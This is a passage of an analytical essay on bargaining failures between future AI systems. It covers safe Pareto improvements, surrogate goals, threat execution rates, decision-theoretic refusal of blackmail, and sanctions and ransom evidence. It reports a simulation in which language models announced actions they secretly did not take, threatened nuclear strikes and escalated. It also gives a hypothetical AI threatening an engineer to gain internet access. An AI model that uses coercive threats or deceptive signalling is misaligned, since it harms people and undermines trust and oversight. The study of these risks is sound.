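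Skeptics can also point to safe Pareto improvements, which help every party whatever strategies they started with. In the version CLR calls simulated conflict, the parties make the same demands, but if bargaining fails, they honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A lottery with the same odds would work as well if both sides agreed on the odds. The loser of either would be tempted to fight anyway, so both sides must bind themselves to the result in advance. CLR mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent with important differences.

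Suppose a clash in the 60/40 game means a war in which each side has an even chance of winning all 100 units but loses 50 either way. The war is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 50 = 0 to each, as in the table. A simulated war has the same odds without the losses, so it is worth 50 to each. If both sides still demand 60 with probability 1/3, they clash as often as before, but each now expects about 45.6 units instead of 40.

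If A is confident that B will back down, it expects 60 and will refuse the seemingly simpler deal of 50 each. B may be equally confident about A. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that both sides have an incentive to claim such confidence whether or not they have it. Similarly, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that whether Alice and Bob are better off playing Chicken or receiving $5 each depends on how they would play. Simulated conflict avoids this difficulty, because replacing a real war with a simulated one helps both sides however likely a war was.

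Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) first formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and their parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions. If both countries send armies to claim the desert, the war is worth −3 to each. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. Each parliament can tell its commission to decide only whether to send the country's leader, without an army, to claim the desert, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face a game with the same structure and payoffs as before, so they should play it in the same way. But whenever there would have been a war, two unarmed leaders turn up instead, and each country actually gets 1.

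If the commissions play the equilibrium in which each claims the desert with probability 1/4, they clash one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know how the commissions will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament must also make its instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because a country that sent its army against an unarmed neighbor would gain 5 at the neighbor's expense.

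"Safe" means only that none of the parties does worse, and the outcome may still be terrible for everyone else. In one of CLR's examples, A demands 50% of the influence over a future superintelligence's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under the safe improvement, both try to take over without using doomsday devices. Both prefer this, but bystanders would still live through the struggle.

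The parties also need an improvement they can use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how common such improvements are by generating 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. They also describe an arrangement that works in almost any game that isn't a pure contest over a fixed total, if an outsider is willing to bet on the result.

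Their example is a version of Chicken in which each player loses 9 in a crash and every other outcome is worth 6 to the two players together. The players choose moves on paper and commit never to crash in reality. They then pay each other so that each ends up with what the paper moves would have brought. If the paper moves lead to a crash, each player must end up with a loss of 9, but together they have really gained 6, so 24 units are left over. They sell the right to this surplus to an outsider in advance. If each player dares with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, and selling it at that price raises their combined expectation from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. However, two superintelligent systems that controlled everything between them would have no outsider to sell to.

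### When each side would want to join

Some agents may be unwilling to adopt an improvement even if it would help everyone when everyone adopts it. Suppose that in the 60/40 game A would have played safe and demanded 40, leaving B with 60. If B agrees to simulated conflict, A no longer fears a war and might demand 60 as well. B would then get 50 on average from the simulated war, less than the 60 it would have got by staying out.

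B would be reassured if A had a property that CLR calls participation independence, which means that A's demands are the same as they would have been if B hadn't joined. If A has this property and B can verify it, joining can't weaken B's bargaining position. Some researchers want a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, under which A's demands must also be the same as if A had known from the start that B wouldn't join. For example, A might expect B to join and therefore demand 60%, whether or not B actually does. If A had known from the start that B wouldn't join, it would have demanded 50%. A then satisfies participation independence but not the stricter condition. If B did stay out, A's higher demand would make a real war more likely.

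The two sides may also fail to agree on an improvement because each wants a different one. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which A will accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while B will accept only a different one, such as a coin toss. A and B would then have to bargain over how to avoid the consequences of failed bargaining.

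DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each side's program keeps its original demand but also lists the outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome such that no other shared outcome is better for both sides. If they don't overlap, the sides clash. In the meeting example, the first assistant could list slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either side, and the second could do the same with slot 2. Slot 3 is the best outcome that appears on both lists, so the meeting takes place and each person gets 1 instead of nothing. Each assistant can still get its favorite slot if its counterpart is more accommodating.

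Under certain assumptions, every agent does at least as well, by its own judgment, with a program of this kind as without one. If all agents use such programs, each gets at least what it would receive in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the 60/40 game, this guarantees each side 40. In a dispute where one side could demand everything, the other is guaranteed only what it would get by surrendering completely. Even this guarantee rules out an executed threat of suffering if the target would rather surrender everything than see the threat carried out, and the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out. The skeptical case here is therefore strong if the assumptions hold.

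One assumption is that no agent believes others will bargain harder against it because it is willing to accept a fallback. This seems reasonable if A offers the fallback only to counterparts that don't raise their demands, since B would lose the fallback by raising its own. But B might not examine A's program closely enough to see this condition. It might notice only that A uses safe Pareto improvements, decline to take part, and push harder. CLR acknowledges that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which makes it exploitable. The repair appears straightforward, but CLR has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

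The timing assumption is harder to reconcile with the problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents choose their commitments independently, so that none expects its choice to influence another's. This fits two systems that lock in their demands without seeing each other. But in Kokotajlo's race, agents commit early to influence others, which the published result doesn't cover. CLR says that in its unpublished work the core argument doesn't seem to rely on independent choices, but that it still needs to check this more precisely.

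Agents must also be able to verify each other's counterfactual behavior, meaning what one agent's commitment would have had it do if the other had made a different commitment. Otherwise, B can't tell whether A would have demanded 60 anyway or raised its demand because B joined. If A is a short program, B can check by running it on a different input, but the check would be much harder for a large learned system, and A might have reason to mislead B.

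CLR is considering whether an agent could avoid this check by adopting a surrogate goal to deflect threats, because others would then need to verify only the change in its goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept (2025)* studies improvements that rely on promises others can later check were kept. Checking afterwards is easier than verifying behavior in advance, but it would deter an agent from breaking a promise only if the agent still had something to lose once the others found out.

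### How early choices could rule out the remedy

The proponents accept much of this answer. DiGiovanni (2026) concedes that advanced AI systems will likely use safe Pareto improvements by default, but in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published on 20 April 2026, he calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", without giving a number.

One of his reasons is that people could rule the option out by accident. For example, developers might strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from its intended goals. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have preserved the option at little risk by allowing surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone, but only if they had thought of this beforehand.

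Early systems could also leave a later agreement possible but remove others' reasons to join it. A system might set high demands because it expects the agreement to make clashes harmless, and its counterparts might then refuse to join. The order of decisions may matter for surrogate goals too. A system that adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands still has a stake in the threats they may provoke, so it has a reason not to inflate its demands. If it chooses its demands first, knowing that a successor with a surrogate goal will face the threats, it has less reason to hold back.

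The Center on Long-Term Risk also doubts that general progress in AI will automatically bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. It reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. This is weak evidence about superintelligent systems, but it matters more for the earlier systems and people whose commitments could bind later ones. Caution is not always the right remedy, because trying to keep safe Pareto improvements possible could excessively delay the commitments needed to put one in place.

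All of these reasons describe mistakes, and a mature system would have to inherit them in a form it couldn't correct. How often they led to real conflict would depend partly on whether they occurred in the same cases as clashing demands. Suppose, using invented figures, that two systems make clashing demands one time in nine and have a working improvement in place 90% of the time. If these were independent, real conflict would follow in one case out of 90. But the haste that leads systems to lock in clashing demands could also lead them to neglect the improvement. If systems that clashed had the improvement in place only half the time, real conflict would follow in one case out of 18.

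## How often threats that are made would be carried out

Clashing demands do harm only if a threatener then carries out its threat, which is step 5 of the chain. Skeptics expect this to happen rarely. Their argument goes back to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which notes that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only when it fails. If the target gives in, the threatener has nothing to carry out, and if the threatener expects the target to refuse, it has no reason to make the threat, so no one is hurt in either case.

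The reasoning is sound for a threatener that knows what its target will do, but it applies much less to one that has to guess.

### Threats that pay although they often fail

In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can spend $500 to set a timer that will destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. Suppose she has set it, and each of them knows everything about the other. Bob would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000, so he pays, and Alice destroys nothing. If she had foreseen a refusal, she would not have set the timer, because she would have spent $500 and gained nothing.

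Now suppose Alice isn't sure whether Bob will pay, and he refuses with probability q. The threat earns her $1,000 if he pays and costs her $500 if he refuses, so she profits on average when 1,000(1 − q) > 500q, or when q is below two-thirds. In general, if D is the demand and C is the cost of carrying out the threat, a threatener that has bound itself to follow through gains on average when q is below D/(D + C). If Bob is as likely to refuse as to pay, Alice makes an average profit of $250 and destroys his money half the time.

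So a perfectly rational threatener may carry out a large share of its threats. Bob's $10,000 isn't part of the condition and matters only because it affects how likely he is to refuse. The cost to Alice matters a great deal. If pressing the button cost her $9,000, she would make the threat only if the chance of refusal was below 10%.

The condition gives the highest risk of refusal that a threatener would accept, not how often its threats actually fail. That depends on how well it can choose its targets. Suppose Alice comes across 1,000 people in Bob's position, half of whom would refuse, and she can study each of them before deciding whether to set the timer. (The numbers are illustrative.)

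| How often Alice predicts correctly | Threats she makes | Threats she carries out | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 70% | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| 90% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

At 60% accuracy, the threatener threatens even people she expects to refuse, because the chance that they will refuse is still below two-thirds. Above two-thirds accuracy, she threatens only those who seem likely to give in, and the share of threats she carries out equals her error rate. If superintelligent systems can predict each other almost perfectly, the skeptics are right that almost no threats would be carried out.

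There are two reasons to doubt that they could, or would, predict each other this well. The first is that a target who would pay has an incentive to look like one who wouldn't, so Alice's accuracy depends on how well targets disguise themselves as well as on how well she reads them. The second is that a threatener racing to commit first may prefer to do so without finding out whether its target will refuse. Baumann mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the side that can't is better off, because it can commit and rely on the other to foresee this and adapt. A threatener that reasons this way won't know which threats would fail before it commits to them.

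### Why a target would refuse

Suppose Alice threatens to press a button that would cost Bob $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. He might refuse because he thinks she is bluffing. But he should do so only if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is below 10%, because paying costs him a tenth of what he stands to lose. When the threatened harm is vastly larger than the demand, the target would have to be nearly certain of a bluff before refusing. This favors the skeptics, since it suggests that few targets would refuse a terrible threat out of disbelief.

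However, a target that gives in to threats it thinks are probably empty will attract empty threats. If bluffers lose nothing by trying, they will keep appearing until only a tiny fraction of threats are real, and the target will then do better to ignore all threats, including the real ones. A threatener that has committed itself to carrying out its threat can avoid being ignored only by proving that commitment, which may be difficult, especially when the threat concerns simulated minds.

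Bob may also refuse even though he believes Alice, because giving in would cost him more than $1,000. Baumann points out that paying one extortionist encourages others. If Bob expects that paying Alice will bring nine more demands for $1,000, giving in will cost him everything he has and gain him nothing. He may also have adopted a policy of refusing before he met Alice.

### Carrying out a threat after it has failed

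In these examples, Alice or her timer presses the button only because she has bound herself. An extortionist that is free to back down may still choose to carry out a threat, most obviously for the sake of its reputation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Alice plans to threaten 20 other people for $1,000 each, and that destroying Bob's money would make each of them 5 percentage points more likely to pay. Pressing the button would then earn her $1,000 on average and cost her $500. She would press it without a timer, and she could profit from threatening Bob even if she was certain he would refuse, so the second half of Schelling's argument fails in this case.

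Baumann says that members of the mafia can gain respect by following through on threats, and that schoolchildren can gain status by bullying. But he expects carrying out threats to usually harm the threatener's reputation, since others become less willing to cooperate with a known extortionist, and the threatener also loses the victim as a trading partner. If two systems controlled everything between them, there would be no third party for a reputation to influence. Systems that could prove their commitments by opening themselves to inspection would also have less need for a record of carrying out threats. The reputational motive therefore seems strongest in a world of many powerful systems that can't easily verify one another's commitments.

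Baumann notes that a threatener may also carry out part of a threat to show that it is serious about the rest. Alice might destroy $1,000 of Bob's money and then repeat her demand. Such demonstrations undermine the first half of Schelling's argument, because the threat does some harm even when it works. If the threat is to create suffering, the demonstration creates some of that suffering, and even a thousandth of the threatened amount could be enormous.

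Partial execution can't help, though, when the threatener will be able to act only long after the dispute is over, and Baumann thinks commitment may be hard to demonstrate in such cases. He imagines an AI system that wants an engineer to connect it to the internet and threatens that if he refuses and it takes over the world anyway, it will kill him. Once it had taken over, it would no longer have a reason to carry out the threat. A threat to fill distant star systems with suffering, made before anyone had reached them, would have the same weakness unless the threatener could commit its successors to carrying it out.

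Some threats would be carried out by accident. Suppose Bob always pays, but Alice's timer fails to register one payment in a hundred and destroys the $9,000 he has left. The fault costs Bob $90 on average and Alice only $5, so Alice, who builds the timer, has little reason to improve it. Bob could offer to pay for a better one, and superintelligent engineers should be able to make such faults very rare. But a threatener that makes itself unable to back down also makes its mistakes harder to correct. For instance, it might wrongly conclude that a target who has complied is only pretending to.

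### More than one threatener or target

If several extortionists threatened the same target, it might be unable to satisfy them all. Baumann calls this a threat auction, in which each extortionist tries to outbid the others with a worse threat. Suppose Bob has $10,000, and each of several Alices has a button that would destroy everything he has and demands $1,000 not to press it. If there are nine Alices, he can pay them all and keep $1,000. If there are ten, paying them all leaves him with nothing, and paying only some doesn't help, because any one of the others can still ruin him. So he may as well refuse them all, and every Alice who has committed to carrying out her threat then presses her button.

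Baumann doubts that such auctions would work very well. Each additional threat increases what the target would lose by giving in, so the target has more reason to refuse and to adopt a general policy of refusing. A tenth extortionist who could see the other nine would therefore stay away. This argument is convincing as long as extortionists learn about each other in time. If they commit to their threats at about the same time without knowing of the others, they discover the problem too late, like two systems that have each locked in a claim to 60% of a resource.

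A threat can also fail because it has many targets. A threat to create suffering affects everyone who cares about suffering, so an extortionist might demand a contribution from all of them at once. Baumann observes that each target would then be tempted to let the others contribute, and would also worry about contributing in vain. If ten targets each complied 95% of the time and decided independently, all ten would comply in only about 60% of cases. A threatener that required all ten to comply would carry out its threat in the other 40%. Baumann thinks this difficulty makes such threats less attractive. That would reduce their number, but any that were still made would be unusually likely to fail. Targets that could coordinate would avoid the problem by agreeing on a single response.

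### What governments do with threats of sanctions

Economic sanctions are a useful comparison because they usually hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, and governments have threatened them often enough for researchers to count the results. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions to change another's policies. Countries imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567.

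The 60% includes cases where governments imposed sanctions without threatening them first, so it isn't the rate at which they carried out their threats. A lecture page, Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, reports that no sanctions followed in almost half of the cases that involved a threat. Governments therefore carried out somewhat more than half of these threats, which is far from rare.

However, the figure leaves out many of the most successful threats. The United States has standing laws that punish any country that sponsors terrorists or explodes a nuclear device, and most countries never break them. Morgan and colleagues count such a law as a threat against a country only if that country breaks it, because they believe that counting every country would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it raises the share of threats that are carried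 out. Suppose a law applies to 100 countries, five of them break it, and the United States punishes three. By the dataset's rule, it carried out three threats out of five. If we count every country that the law was meant to deter, it carried out three out of 100. A superintelligent system with a standing threat against everyone might also seem to carry out most of its threats or very few, depending on which ones we counted.

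Other rules push the figure the other way. A vague statement that sanctions are possible is enough for a case to enter the dataset, and the researchers treat a case as closed if nobody mentions it for a year. Many of these threats were never commitments. Where governments had committed themselves, they presumably carried out a larger share of the threats that failed to make the target give in.

*Sanction threats* (Morgan 2025) summarizes the research as suggesting that threats of sanctions often work while imposed sanctions often fail. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) puts the success rate of imposed sanctions at around 30%. The usual explanation is selection. Countries that would give way under sanctions tend to give way when threatened, so the countries that are actually sanctioned are mostly the stubborn ones. If so, when threats are more credible, the countries that end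 up sanctioned should be even more stubborn. Weber's dissertation, which covers 1989 to 2015, finds that sanctions imposed by the European Union succeed more often than American ones. Weber attributes this to the greater credibility of American threats, since the president can act alone.

To explain why governments impose sanctions that usually fail, Morgan and Kobayashi discuss a 1999 model by Morgan and Anne Miers. The sender (the country making the threat) doesn't know whether its target is weak, and would give in once sanctions began, or tough, and never would. A weak target may hold out at first, hoping to pass for a tough one. If the sender always backed down, every weak target would hold out, so the sender must sometimes impose the sanctions.

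Suppose half of all targets are weak and winning the dispute is worth 100 to either side. Brief sanctions cost the sender 10 and a weak target 100. Against a tough target, the sanctions drag on and cost the sender 45. In equilibrium, weak targets hold out half the time. A target that holds out therefore has a 1/3 chance of being weak, and imposing sanctions is worth 1/3 × 90 − 2/3 × 45 = 0 to the sender, the same as backing down. When a target holds out, the sender imposes sanctions half the time, so a weak target gains nothing on average by holding out.

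Overall, the target gives in at once in 25% of cases. The sender backs down in 37.5% and imposes sanctions in the other 37.5%, and only a third of those sanctions work. Yet threatening is worth 25 on average to the sender, and neither side has made a mistake or committed to anything irrevocable. The sender carries out more than a third of its threats because it can't tell the two kinds of target apart.

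The same model also gives the skeptics some support. If a weak target loses 900 instead of 100 from brief sanctions, the sender needs to impose them only one time in ten when the target holds out, because a small chance of a much larger loss is just as frightening. The sender then carries out only 7.5% of its threats. By this logic, threats of extreme suffering would rarely need to be carried out.

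Real governments may not reason like this. Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from the model against the TIES data and found no support for them, including the prediction that senders impose sanctions less often when the sanctions would cost the target more. Senders and targets seemed to take very little notice of each other, and Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that sanctions may be better understood as a form of law enforcement. The sanctions record therefore shows that states often carry out threats, but it is poor evidence of why they do. Superintelligent systems would also presumably watch each other more closely.

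Sanctions also differ from the threats in the conflict pathway because a government can lift them, so it may impose them in the hope that the target will still give in, as about 30% do. Alice can't hope for this after pressing her button, because Bob then has nothing left to save. A threat of suffering could be of either kind. A threatener that could inflict suffering gradually, and stop when the target gave in, would still have a reason to carry out its threat, unlike one that could only commit a single irreversible act.

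### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models can record both what a threatener announces and what it privately decides. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. Every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action, and secretly chose one that could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

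The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". In 77 cases, or 27%, the opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did not carry them out, and its opponents learned to discount them. The 27% measures only how often targets stepped back, not how often threats were carried out.

The most extreme threats can be roughly compared with what the models then did. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would destroy cities. In one game, Gemini threatened the other side's population centers and declared that "we either win together or perish together". All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2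 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of smaller nuclear strikes in the other. Claude threatened a strategic attack in 64% of its games and never launched one.

This looks like what the skeptics predict for the worst threats. Restraint was much weaker at lower levels of escalation. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. The victims seldom backed down afterwards (14% in one of Payne's counts and 18% in another).

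The games also show how predictions can fail at critical moments. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff. GPT-5.2 then ordered the series of strikes that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Even Claude, the best forecaster of the three, underestimated its opponent by at least a fifth of the distance from the neutral option to all-out war in 6% of its predictions, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11%. An opponent's past behavior was a poor guide once its situation changed, and a dispute between superintelligent systems over the long-term future would be a new situation for both.

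Credible threats didn't reliably prevent escalation. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other's credibility as high, but they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, but they played 40 turns without going beyond talk of using nuclear weapons. With one game for each pair, these results show only that credibility can accompany either outcome.

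These numbers don't establish rates for AI systems in general. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The rules also favored aggression, because the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. In one scenario the leaders were told that allies would desert them if they looked weak, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, so the games lacked the targets Schelling's argument depends on, which give in when a threat is frightening enough.

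The models couldn't bind themselves, inspect each other or sign an enforceable settlement, but both sides of the dispute expect superintelligent systems to be able to do all three. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Project Kahn among the environments in which it may test whether models' bargaining behavior rules out safe Pareto improvements. A version with binding commitments would be more informative about step 5, particularly if it recorded how often a model set up an automatic punishment, had its demand refused and had to let the punishment go ahead.

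## Whether a known policy of refusal deters extortion

The skeptics' main objection to step 3 of the chain is that an extortionist would get nothing from a target known never to give in. If the objection holds, extortionists would make hardly any threats, so it would matter little how often they carried them out.

### The argument for refusing

If a threatener foresees refusal and so makes no threat, the target never suffers the consequences of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make this argument precise in *Functional Decision Theory* with a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. The victim now receives a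 letter saying that the program is running.

An agent that follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, would pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its whole decision procedure, including in the mind of anyone who is predicting that procedure. The blackmailer will have foreseen the output, and will have started the program only if that output is "pay". The agent prefers losing nothing to losing $1,000, so it refuses, and the blackmailer never sends it a letter.

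Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, recommend refusal on similar grounds. They want an agent to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, before it takes account of what it has observed. Philosophers call such decision theories updateless. An updateless agent compares policies as if no blackmail letter had arrived yet. It chooses to refuse because that policy, unlike paying, doesn't attract blackmail, and it still refuses after a letter arrives.

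*On Functional Decision Theory* disputes that this is rational and objects to judging a choice by how well the people who make it tend to fare. Suppose one box contains $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind. You can see that both boxes are full. Taking both is certain to leave you $1,000 richer than taking only the second, even though people who would take both seldom find the million there. By the same reasoning, a victim who has already received the blackmailer's letter ends up $999,000 worse off by refusing than by paying.

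Deterrence doesn't depend on who is right about this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following causal decision theory would pay to bind itself to refuse before any blackmail began. The blackmailer would then leave it alone too, because she cares only whether the victim will refuse, whatever the reason. But an agent that relies on binding itself has to foresee the danger and act before the threatener does.

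### How good the prediction has to be

If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusal has a price. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and someone who pays loses $1,000, so refusing is still better. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and functional decision theory would recommend paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011%, but their own sums require 0.11%.)

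In general, if D is how bad the target considers the concession and H is how bad it considers the threatened harm, refusing is better only when the chance of a mistaken threat is below D/H. This is a problem for the skeptics, because refusal is hardest to justify when the threat is worst. If an extortionist threatens suffering that the target considers a billion times worse than the concession, the target should refuse only if the chance of a mistaken threat is below one in a billion. Even if conceding once would bring a thousand more demands, the chance would have to be below about one in a million.

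A blackmailer could exploit this. If everyone knows that she makes mistakes 0.09% of the time, she can lower her demand to $800. Refusing would still cost $900 on average, so an agent that refused to pay $1,000 would pay $800. She profits from her errors, so she has a reason not to become a better predictor. If she stopped predicting and threatened everyone, under functional decision theory her victims should pay the full $1,000, unless their policy influenced her decision to stop predicting.

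### A threatener that binds itself too

Baumann points out that even when agents can read each other's source code, the threatener may commit itself as firmly as the target. The table shows this as a game with the payoffs from his example of Alice and Bob, listing Alice's gain or loss first.

| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob refuses unless the threatener can't be deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only people who will pay | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
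| Alice threatens regardless and follows through | −$500, −$10,000 | +$1,000, −$1,000 |

There are two stable outcomes. In one, Bob refuses everyone, so Alice does best to threaten only people who will pay, and she leaves him alone. In the other, Alice threatens people whether or not they will pay, so Bob does best to make an exception for her, and she collects $1,000. Each side prefers to be rigid against a flexible opponent, but both get their worst result if both are rigid. The payoffs don't determine which side will prevail.

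The table also shows that, whatever Alice has decided, Bob never does worse by making the exception. He has a reason to refuse everyone only if his policy affects her decision, so she must learn of it, or correctly predict it, before she binds herself. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that this is often too much to assume. People who recommend a firm policy expect the other side to respond to it as best it can. But they don't choose their own policy by responding to the other side's, because they don't want to be exploited, and the other side may reason the same way.

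Updateless reasoning doesn't break the deadlock. Baumann notes that an updateless target might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. An updateless threatener could also ignore evidence that the target will refuse. If both do so, they are back in a game of Chicken, and each will be bolder the more it expected the other to be timid. Updateless reasoning can still save an agent from a thoughtless commitment, such as one it made before considering another fair way to divide things.

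Other threateners may not consider the target's policy at all. An AI system might make threats because its training rewarded threats against opponents that usually gave in, or because it enjoys a rival's losses. Knowing that the target will refuse wouldn't deter such a system.

Defenders of refusal have a good answer to at least part of this. If a target gave in to everyone who seemed impossible to deter, every extortionist would have a reason to make itself impossible to deter and to hide that it had done so on purpose. The target should therefore refuse even these threateners, unless it can tell those that were built that way by accident from their imitators. This protects the target against imitators, but an accidental extortionist will still carry out its threat when refused.

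AI systems may also not be inclined to refuse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no clear pressure favoring systems that follow theories like functional decision theory, since a system that follows causal decision theory can copy their successes by committing itself in advance. Some methods of training by trial and error even favor causal reasoning in problems of this kind. A superintelligent system that reasoned causally would probably see the value of a refusal policy, but adopting one would not deter rivals that had already committed themselves.

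### Fewer threats, with more of them carried out

Refusal prevents some threats and ensures that the rest fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 systems could threaten a target and none of them bluffs. If the target is known to give in nine times out of ten, all 1,000 make their threats.

| The target's policy | Threats made | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to 90% of threats | 1,000 | 100 |
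| Always refuses, which deters 50% of threateners | 500 | 500 |
| Always refuses, which deters 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Always refuses, which deters 99% | 10 | 10 |

If a target would otherwise give in to 90% of threats, a policy of refusal reduces the number of threats carried out only if it deters more than 90% of threateners. If the target would give in to 99%, the policy must deter more than 99%. Because people give in more readily to worse threats, refusal must deter a very high share of the worst ones to prevent more suffering than it causes.

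The comparison understates the case for refusal, because giving in encourages others to make threats. If a target that gave in attracted 2,000 threats instead of 1,000, extorters would carry out 200 of them. A refusal policy would lead to fewer if it deterred more than 80% of the original 1,000, and the target would also keep whatever it would have handed over.

Bob doesn't have to refuse every time, because Alice's threat pays on average only if the chance of refusal is below two-thirds. If Bob is known to refuse at random 70% of the time, threatening him costs Alice $50 on average, which deters her as surely as if he always refused. Any threatener that can't be deterred then carries out its threat in 70% of cases instead of all of them. However, Bob must really leave the decision to chance, which an altruistic target would find hard if the threat was of astronomical suffering.

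### What happens when governments refuse to pay ransoms

Kidnappings offer a rare chance to see whether refusal works. According to Baumann, all the major Western powers have signed a commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain keep to it. The public promise helps to bind a government because breaking it would damage the government's credibility.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. Its statistical model allows the rate of kidnappings to change abruptly at dates estimated from the data. Kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

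These figures support the claim that giving in invites more threats, but they don't show whether refusal saves lives. If concessions raise the number of kidnappings by 64% to 87%, refusing lowers it by 39% to 47%. Suppose that a quarter of hostages die when governments make concessions (an invented figure). Refusal would then reduce total deaths only if fewer than about 41% to 47% of hostages died when governments refused. Countries that make concessions may also differ in other ways from those that don't, which makes the effect of concessions harder to estimate.

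Earlier writers doubted that refusal deterred kidnappers at all. In 2014, The Times of Israel reported a talk in which Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the American research institute RAND, called the evidence for deterrence "meager and unconvincing", although he thought governments had other sound reasons to refuse. The study by Brandt and colleagues, published two years later, is better evidence than he had, but it measures the effect of concessions and doesn't show that refusal stops kidnappings. Terrorists have continued to kidnap American and British citizens despite their governments' policies of refusal.

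*Four Myths About Ransoms*, which also predates the study and argues that governments should pay, suggests why. Most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands and ask for money later as a "Plan B". They take hostages mainly to intimidate and make propaganda. When the Islamic State group held the American journalist James Foley, it reportedly asked for 100 million euros but didn't seem very interested in getting it.

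A group like this may gain more from the publicity of killing a hostage than it loses by the killing. In the earlier game, this would be like Alice benefiting from pressing the button, so that even certain refusal wouldn't stop her. Superintelligent extortionists would presumably have less use for publicity, and they might know a target's policy far better than kidnappers do, and both differences favor the skeptics. But an AI system that valued its rival's suffering, or wanted a reputation for ruthlessness, would resemble the kidnappers.

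### Disagreement about what counts as a threat

An agent that refuses threats but welcomes trade has to tell them apart. That depends on what the other party would have done by default, a baseline that Baumann admits is vague. Even when the baseline is clear, the target often can't observe it.

Suppose system A proposes to dismantle a planet for its materials, which would be a loss of 50 to system B, and offers to leave the planet alone in exchange for resources worth 10 to B. The offer is a trade that B should accept if A wants the materials, but it is extortion if A picked the planet only because B cares about it. B can't tell which it is, and if B refuses when A meant to use the planet anyway, B loses the planet.

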